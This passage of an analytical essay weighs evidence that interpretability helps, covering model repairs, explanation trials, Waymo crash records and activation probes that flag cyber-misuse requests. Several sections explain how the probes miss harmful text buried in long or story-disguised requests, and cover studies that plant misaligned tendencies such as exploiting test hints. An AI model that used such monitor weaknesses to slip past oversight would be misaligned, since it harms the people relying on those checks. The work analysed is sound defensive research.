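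Whether a repair is worth this drawback depends on the operational profile. The original network finds 86.6 per cent of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2 per cent in those without. In COCO, 99 per cent of photographs with a racket also contain a person, so the network finds 86.1 per cent of rackets overall. A repair that made it as good without people as with them would raise this only to 86.6 per cent. If half of these photographs had no people, the same repair would raise the overall rate from 63.9 to 86.6 per cent.

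In controlled tests with strong spurious links, Plumb and colleagues' method produced networks that were more accurate on balanced images than those produced by five earlier methods. They cite a large review of methods for making image classifiers robust, which found that the only consistently successful ones retrained on several orders of magnitude more data. Knowing the specific fault allowed Plumb and colleagues to improve robustness without that extra data. This is good evidence that diagnosis helps, although the diagnosis came from a black-box test.

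They also tried a white-box version of the repair. They trained a probe to detect people in the tennis-racket network's internal representation, then used it to add or remove a person there instead of in the image. The balanced score rose from 79.9 to 81.0 with this version and to 80.5 with image editing, but the difference between the two methods was smaller than the variation between runs. The white-box version preserved performance on ordinary photographs better, while image editing did more to close the performance gap between images of rackets with and without people. The white-box version's main advantage was that it needed only a label for whether each image contained a person, not an outline of every object.

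### Side effects and lasting repairs

Engineers can also try to correct a model without retraining it, by steering its internal activity while it runs. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty to make them more truthful about their behaviour, but this also made the models confess to faults they did not have. The study used steering to investigate models rather than repair them, but an engineer would want to rule out the same side effect before using steering in a product.

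Partly undoing the training that caused a fault can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues averaged the weights of an age-biased medical model with those of the original model. The model gave biased answers about as often as before when 80 per cent of the change from the bias training remained, and the bias weakened substantially only at 60 per cent or less. The model's medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards the original's as the researchers reduced the change, so an engineer who checked only general performance could have mistaken this for a repair. The method also needs a version of the model from before the fault, which may not exist.

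A repair also has to survive later training. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) provides a way to test this for repairs made by ordinary retraining. The researchers planted two faults, a tendency to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions and a broader tendency to misbehave after training on insecure code. They tried to remove these faults with three standard methods, including imitation of good responses and reinforcement learning, and gave each method the same number of prompts and updates. They then trained the repaired models further, either on data like those that had caused the fault or on unrelated reasoning problems, and checked whether the fault returned. Training on unrelated problems is closer to normal development, where a company repairs a model and then keeps training it for other reasons. Running a feature-removal method through the same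 procedure would show whether its repairs last longer than those made by retraining, and how much it harms the model's other abilities.

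## Experiments with people who use explanations

When engineers fail to find or repair a fault, explanations might still help users notice wrong outputs and overrule them. Researchers have tested this in trials with thousands of people, often by giving everyone the same outputs but showing explanations only to some.

Users can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong output (over-reliance) and rejecting a right one (under-reliance). An explanation can reduce one and increase the other. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations on insurance claims, 80 of which are right.

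| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 84 |

The explanations make the clerk more likely to agree with any recommendation, right or wrong. Under-reliance falls from 10 to 5 per cent and over-reliance rises from 40 to 60 per cent, so accuracy stays the same. But the clerk now accepts the system's mistakes one and a half times as often, which makes the results worse overall if those mistakes do more harm than the clerk's.

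In general, if a system is right with probability a, and explanations raise the acceptance of right outputs by r and of wrong outputs by w, then

change in accuracy = a·r − (1 − a)·w.

For the clerk, the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0 percentage points. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, the same shift in behaviour would raise accuracy from 88.5 to 92.25 per cent, still below the 95 per cent the clerk would reach by accepting every output. A trial therefore has to report separately how often people accept right and wrong outputs, and compare the team's accuracy with that of the machine alone.

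### Readable models and large errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same in every condition.

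People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The more important test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.3 in the second, which used lower prices.

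The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment. The warning's success supports this explanation, and such warnings may be an easy remedy.

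The researchers designed the misleading apartments by looking at the readable model's weights and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. Transparency therefore helped them find a fault, even though it hindered the participants who were trying to price apartments.

### Explanations and acceptance

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a weakness in earlier trials that had reported benefits from explanations. In every such trial they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than either people alone or people working with the AI. In one trial, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1 per cent of the time without help and 74.6 per cent of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent. When the AI is more accurate than people, an explanation that merely persuades them to agree with the AI will look useful.

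Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

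On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when an expert wrote them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

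Book reviews were an exception, as the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. People working alone would have correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen obvious errors and become more sceptical. Participants' own accounts fit this.

### Clinicians with a biased model

In a trial published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw some cases with a standard model's predictions and some with a systematically biased model's. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations in the form of images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

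| Help from the model | Change from the clinicians' baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points. Explanations recovered only about two of those points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible but a full recovery is very unlikely. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanation images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have recognised these as poor evidence of pneumonia, but they would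 then have had to make the diagnosis without the model's help.

A smaller trial using brain scans also found little extra benefit from explanations. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons improved from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw an AI's prediction. A heat map raised this to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

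### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

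Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When the people were better, the team outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

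This is good evidence that adding an explanation does not usually change a team's performance greatly. It is weaker evidence that explanations never help, because the comparison is mostly between different experiments, whose tasks and participants varied widely. The average could be near zero because some explanations help and others do harm.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that earlier trials had found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. In a simple version of this idea, a user checks an output when

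p · v > c,

where p is the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, v is the value of doing so and c is the cost of checking. An explanation can lower c.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

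On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are tedious to solve, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because they took a lot of work to follow. In an exploratory group, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.

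Incentives had the predicted effect too. People relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a check always finds the right exit, checking raises expected earnings by 10 cents at the higher reward and by 0.2 cents at the lower one.

These are the clearest results in favour of explanations, but the mazes suited them unusually well because every wrong answer came with an explanation containing an error that anyone could see without special knowledge. Few explanations of real models have this property. For example, a heat map over an X-ray may look equally reasonable whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

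Together, the trials suggest that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out, and if wrong answers tend to produce explanations that users can see are wrong. The apartment model's weights did not meet this condition, because knowing how much a bathroom adds to the model's estimate does not show users what an unusual apartment is worth.

The condition is more about evidence for the answer than about what caused the output. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, even if the AI found the exit by a different method. An explanation used as evidence in this way doesn't have to be faithful to the model's computation. Tracing the computation is more useful when nobody can check the answer directly, but the user must then also judge whether the traced cause is a good reason, as the clinicians had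 to.

### Language models that give reasons and sources

Language models usually justify their answers, even when the user doesn't ask them to. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied these justifications in a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it came with clickable sources.

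Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the condition about checking, since a link lets the user test an answer against something other than the model's words. But sources can be irrelevant or invented, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on them.

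People also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted themselves, though only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. This finding is consistent with the maze results, in which a visible error in the explanation made people doubt the answer.

Written reasoning gives users more to check, but it can be hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning more demanding and frustrating than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or algorithm-generated reasoning designed to be correct.

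*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested R1's reasoning on high-school graduates, who judged answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They could follow the subject but usually could not solve the problems. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
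|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures do not support this well. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It raised overall accuracy from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent, the same increase as the two-sided arguments produced. The one-sided argument comes closer to persuading people regardless of whether the answer is right.

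The groups were also too small to rank the methods. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly seven points, or more if some participants were generally more trusting than others. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted fell by seven points with two-sided arguments, but this could easily be chance.

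Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83 per cent of cases and the full reasoning helpful in 56.5 per cent. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 66.7 per cent judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent trial, in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, its five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more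 accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

Part of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning group still did better when Spitzer and colleagues controlled for whether the advice was correct. But its advantage over the diagnosis-only group was not significant at the usual level after they allowed for differences among the radiologists, or when they considered only cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format. The last comparison left out many informative cases, so it is not strong evidence that the reasoning had no effect.

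In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning accepted 30.4 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 25.0 to 30.6 per cent among those who saw only a diagnosis. They accepted 91 to 94 per cent of its right diagnoses, compared with 81 to 90 per cent. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but it seems to have reduced under-reliance more than over-reliance. This is a benefit, but it does little to stop the model's own failures.

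Listing alternatives did not make radiologists more critical either. Those who saw five possible diagnoses accepted the first one in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Judging by the exam study, an argument against the model's answer may be more useful than a list of other answers, but none of these trials compared the two directly.

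In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the overall estimates in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone.

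That finding differs from the 2024 analysis, but it does not show that explanations help people catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. People with AI help can also do better than people working alone by agreeing more often with an accurate AI, as in the clerk's example with a better system. The newer trials make it more plausible that sources and step-by-step reasoning help some users, but they do not resolve the older concern about over-reliance.

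### Habit, training and rare failures

Most of these trials lasted one session. Over months, a radiologist might learn which kinds of scan a model misreads and make better use of its explanations, or might stop reading the explanations after a long run of correct diagnoses. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their combined results do not show how working with AI affects learning, skill retention or an organisation's performance.

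Training could also matter. Many participants were online workers with no experience of the system, and in the 2026 analysis such workers tended to benefit less from AI than other people. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, but medical experience differs from practice with a particular tool and feedback on its mistakes. People who operate a system every day may therefore use explanations better than these trials suggest, or may need them less.

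An experiment cannot measure over-reliance if its participants see only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but it used this design, so explanations that persuaded participants to accept all advice would have produced perfect accuracy.

Rare failures are the hardest to study. The AI was wrong on half of the exam questions, a fifth of the mazes and 16 per cent of the reviews, far more often than is acceptable in a critical system. An experiment needs about 385 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, that explanations reduce over-reliance from 50 to 40 per cent. If the system fails once in 1,000 outputs, each group would have to review about 385,000 outputs, which would take more than 19,000 people reviewing 20 each.

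Researchers can make failures more common to keep a trial affordable, but this also gives participants more reason to check the system's outputs. By the formula above, the expected benefit of checking is 200 times smaller when a system fails once in 1,000 outputs than when it fails once in five. People who gladly use an explanation in the laboratory might therefore not read it at work. Average accuracy would barely fall, even if the few errors they missed were the most harmful ones. In a related argument from 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues said that a person who lowers a team's average accuracy may still be worth including if that person prevents rare, very harmful errors.

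## Records and incident investigations of deployed systems

Experiments have to make failures common enough to count, whereas records of deployed systems contain failures at the frequency they occur in use. A record gives a failure rate if it counts both failures and exposure, such as miles driven or requests handled. An investigation of a single incident can identify a cause but usually not a rate, because it starts from a failure and does not count the occasions when nothing went wrong.

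### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

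| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, assuming that crashes are independent and that the human figures are exact.

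At the fleet's rate for reported injuries, a ten-mile trip has about a one-in-150,000 chance of involving a crash that hurts someone. Deaths are harder to assess. The fleet has driven almost all of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

The reductions differ by type of crash. The fleet had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and seven involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from an expected 169 to 88, so they make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

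### How much the comparison depends on the human figures

Human drivers do not report every crash, so estimating their crash rate requires assumptions. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police and raises the human injury crash rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions of 977 incidents that operators of automated vehicles had reported to the federal government between 2021 and 2024, and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This removed trivial contacts, which operators had to report but ordinary drivers usually don't. Waymo's cars, which drove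 about 50 million miles without a human driver, were involved in 64 of the 159 remaining crashes while driving that way.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side or angle collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
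| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists are too uncertain to support any conclusion, because even 50 million miles of driving provide too little data on some types of crash.

In both comparisons the fleet crashes less than human drivers, but the human crash rates they use are very different. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and relatively dangerous. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. The fleet's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90 per cent below the human rate by Waymo's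 method and 76 per cent below it by the figures from Teoh and colleagues. We can therefore be much more confident that the fleet crashes less than about how much less.

Injuries were also lower partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries did. This is a good argument that empty cars do not explain most of the reduction.

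Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a fleet "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a regulator could reasonably ask a machine to match a careful driver instead.

### What the record can establish

The fleet record is strong evidence of reliability, and it does not depend on knowing why the cars' networks made their decisions. The crashes and miles driven show how often these cars injure people on these streets, so for this purpose, those who think measured behaviour is enough are right.

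The record is weaker evidence about future conditions. It covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software, because dividing them would leave too few for each version. The earlier *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, so about four-fifths of the current total comes from later driving. Applying the whole record to a new version requires assuming that it is no worse than the earlier ones, which Waymo judges in a separate review before each release.

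The record also does not show which engineering methods made the cars reliable. If Waymo's engineers had used an interpretability tool, its effect would be mixed with the effects of better sensors, more training data and cautious routes. To isolate the tool's effect, they would have to compare similar versions of the driving system developed with and without it.

### Records without mileage

Most operators of driverless cars do not publish their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

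Researchers can still study what kinds of crashes these vehicles have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports from all operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times as large, depending on the definitions), as did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times as large).

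The share of a fleet's crashes that involve such a turn does not show how often the fleet crashes. Suppose that 20 of every 100 human crashes involve such a turn. Over the same distance, one fleet has ten crashes, of which one involves such a turn, and another has 200, of which 20 do. Both fleets have half the human share of turning crashes, but the second crashes 20 times as often as the first.

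The way operators describe crashes can also distort a record. Jang used a language model to sort the written descriptions and checked the results against separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. The language model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which, according to those data, the automated vehicle had struck the other party. Jang attributes this to the wording of the descriptions, which the operators write themselves. In 18 per cent of the crashes with a deployed airbag, the description did not mention the airbag and the language model classified the crash as one that nobody would have reported to the police.

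### Trends and clustered failures

A record with mileage can also show whether a system is improving, but only if the analysis allows for failures that come in clusters. Pan and colleagues demonstrate this with 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, by four companies' test cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they model the expected number of disengagements in month t as

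expected disengagements = miles driven that month × exp(α + βt).

Here α sets the company's starting rate and β is the trend. Including the miles matters because Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies but the lowest rate.

The simplest version of this model assumes that disengagements are independent random events, so the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice their mean. This can happen if disengagements cluster in certain months, or if the company changes its routes or cars. Pan and colleagues correct for the extra variation by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the ratio of actual to assumed variance, a factor of about 1.4 for Waymo. The table gives the corrected results, with the trends converted to percentages.

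| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1 to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1 to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4 to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6 to +5.5% |

After the correction, Waymo's trend is indistinguishable from zero, and Pan and colleagues advise continued monitoring. Without it, the interval would run from −4.2 to +0.1 per cent, and an analyst might have reported an improvement. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved even after the correction. The correction widens the intervals but does not explain why the failures cluster.

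Adjusting for mileage can change the direction of a trend. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the monthly number of autonomous-vehicle incidents rose very slightly between 2020 and 2024, while the number per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate also divided incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone, so it is not a true failure rate for any fleet.

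### How a probe monitors a language model

Language models have no equally complete public record of failures and exposure, but developers have begun to monitor deployed models with probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

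Let x_j be the list of numbers that represents the j-th token of a request inside Gemini. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for the token. It then averages the scores over all n tokens:

request score = (1/n) × Σ w·x_j + b.

The developers choose the weights w and the offset b by training the probe on requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request or send it for closer inspection. The probe takes little extra computation because it uses numbers that Gemini calculates anyway, whereas a text monitor is a second language model that has to process the whole request.

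Averaging works badly when a harmful passage sits inside a long request. Suppose that 50 harmful tokens score 8 each, every other token scores −1, b is zero, and the system flags any average above zero. In a request of 100 tokens the average is 3.5, so the system flags it. If the same passage appears in a request of 1,000 tokens, the average is −0.55 and the system does not flag it.

One solution is to average over short stretches of text and use the highest result, so that the rest of a long request doesn't dilute a harmful passage. But a longer request has more stretches that could cause a false alarm. If each stretch had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing one, a harmless request with 900,000 stretches would trigger an alarm 59 per cent of the time.

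### Accuracy, cost and unfamiliar inputs

Kramár and colleagues compared several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor. All the test data differed in some way from the training data. The long requests in the test data contained large amounts of code, and the disguised attacks hid a harmful request inside a story.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary long requests flagged |
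|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe that learns which tokens to weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The first two probes were useful on short requests but almost useless on long ones. The long tests used a different set of harmful requests, but these were probably not much harder to recognise, since Flash and the third probe missed fewer of them than of the short ones. The third probe did this even though its training data contained no long requests. Training on long requests also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. No probe handled disguised attacks well, and Flash missed a fifth of them.

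Kramár and colleagues' best probe had an error of 2.38 per cent on their overall measure, which penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, compared with 2.04 per cent for Flash and 2.21 per cent for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These main results do not support their statement that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested. The probes' advantage is that they are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

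Combining the probe with a language model worked best. The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model reads the requests whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. One such combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a million requests contain 100 attacks. A probe that misses 8.6 per cent of attacks and flags 0.7 per cent of harmless requests would catch 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Blocking all those users would make the service less reliable, so a second check is worthwhile.

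### A probe for long tasks

In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the company Reflection AI reported a probe that beat text monitors on long tasks (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). They trained it on the internal activity of their model Beam during multi-step agent tasks. The probe keeps a running memory of earlier tokens and updates its score at every new one. It was trained on labels for individual requests and actions rather than whole conversations, so it can flag a harmful step without flagging the harmless ones around it.

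Each monitor was set to flag about 5 per cent of harmless conversations in a separate set of data. The probe then caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a language model used as a text monitor. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had learned from over a million labelled passages, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model given written instructions and one chance to judge each passage. The labels came from language models, so the scores measure agreement with a more elaborate automated judge.

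The probe's advantage shrank on less familiar material. Among isolated requests, the probe flagged 78.7 per cent of the harmful ones and 5.7 per cent of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 flagged 75.5 per cent and 2.9 per cent. Alfano and colleagues found that the text monitors did better at low false-alarm rates. All the monitors became less accurate as more text preceded the harmful passage, though the probe kept its lead.

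They also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without detection fell from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But at least one attack still succeeded undetected for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

With 64 simultaneous users, monitoring slowed the model's output by 4.8 per cent when the probe shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6 per cent when the probe had its own.

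Banks are interested in similar monitoring. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast for the finance publication Risk.net, features two quantitative analysts at Barclays discussing their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. This is evidence that a large bank considers the approach worth developing, but judging its effect would require a failure rate.

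### Why a monitor does not need to find the cause

A probe can make a system more reliable without explaining any of its decisions. The chance that a harmful output reaches the user is

chance of harm = chance of a harmful output × chance that the monitor misses it.

In the replayed attacks, the second factor was 0.56/8.27, or about 7 per cent. The reduction is the same whether the probe detects malicious intent, hacking vocabulary or some unnamed pattern. It requires only an association between the internal activity and the harm, the lowest level in Joshi and colleagues' ranking of causal claims.

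However, the association must still hold in use, and the probes that failed on long requests show how easily it can break. Testing exposed that failure without explaining any individual decision, though knowing what a probe detects might help an engineer predict which other inputs will defeat it. The model and its probe may also fail together, because a disguise that causes the model to treat a harmful request as harmless may change the activity that the probe reads. A text monitor built on a different model may be less likely to share that weakness.

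The probe results are therefore good evidence that access to a model's internals is useful, but much weaker evidence that understanding the model is useful, because the developers did not have to understand the activity that the probes measured. To show that probes improved a deployed system, a company would also have to publish how many harmful outputs the monitor missed in real use, how many harmless requests it blocked, and the corresponding figures from before the probes were introduced.

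### The pneumonia model

Investigations can show what people need to know to find and correct a particular fault. One of the best-known examples is the pneumonia case that Durán discusses and that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77.

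Another system learned readable rules from the same data, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule reflected the treatment of patients with asthma, who usually went straight to intensive care. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed.

A readable model exposed a pattern in the data, and medical knowledge showed why acting on it would be dangerous, so nobody had to trace the network's computations to find the problem. A black-box test could also have found the pattern, by changing only the asthma entry in patients' records and comparing the predictions. But someone would have had to think of testing asthma, whereas the readable model displayed the rule to people who were not looking for it.

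Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on the data. It adds up a contribution from each patient characteristic and from some pairs of characteristics, and people can graph each contribution. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but an expert can delete or redraw the asthma term in such a model.

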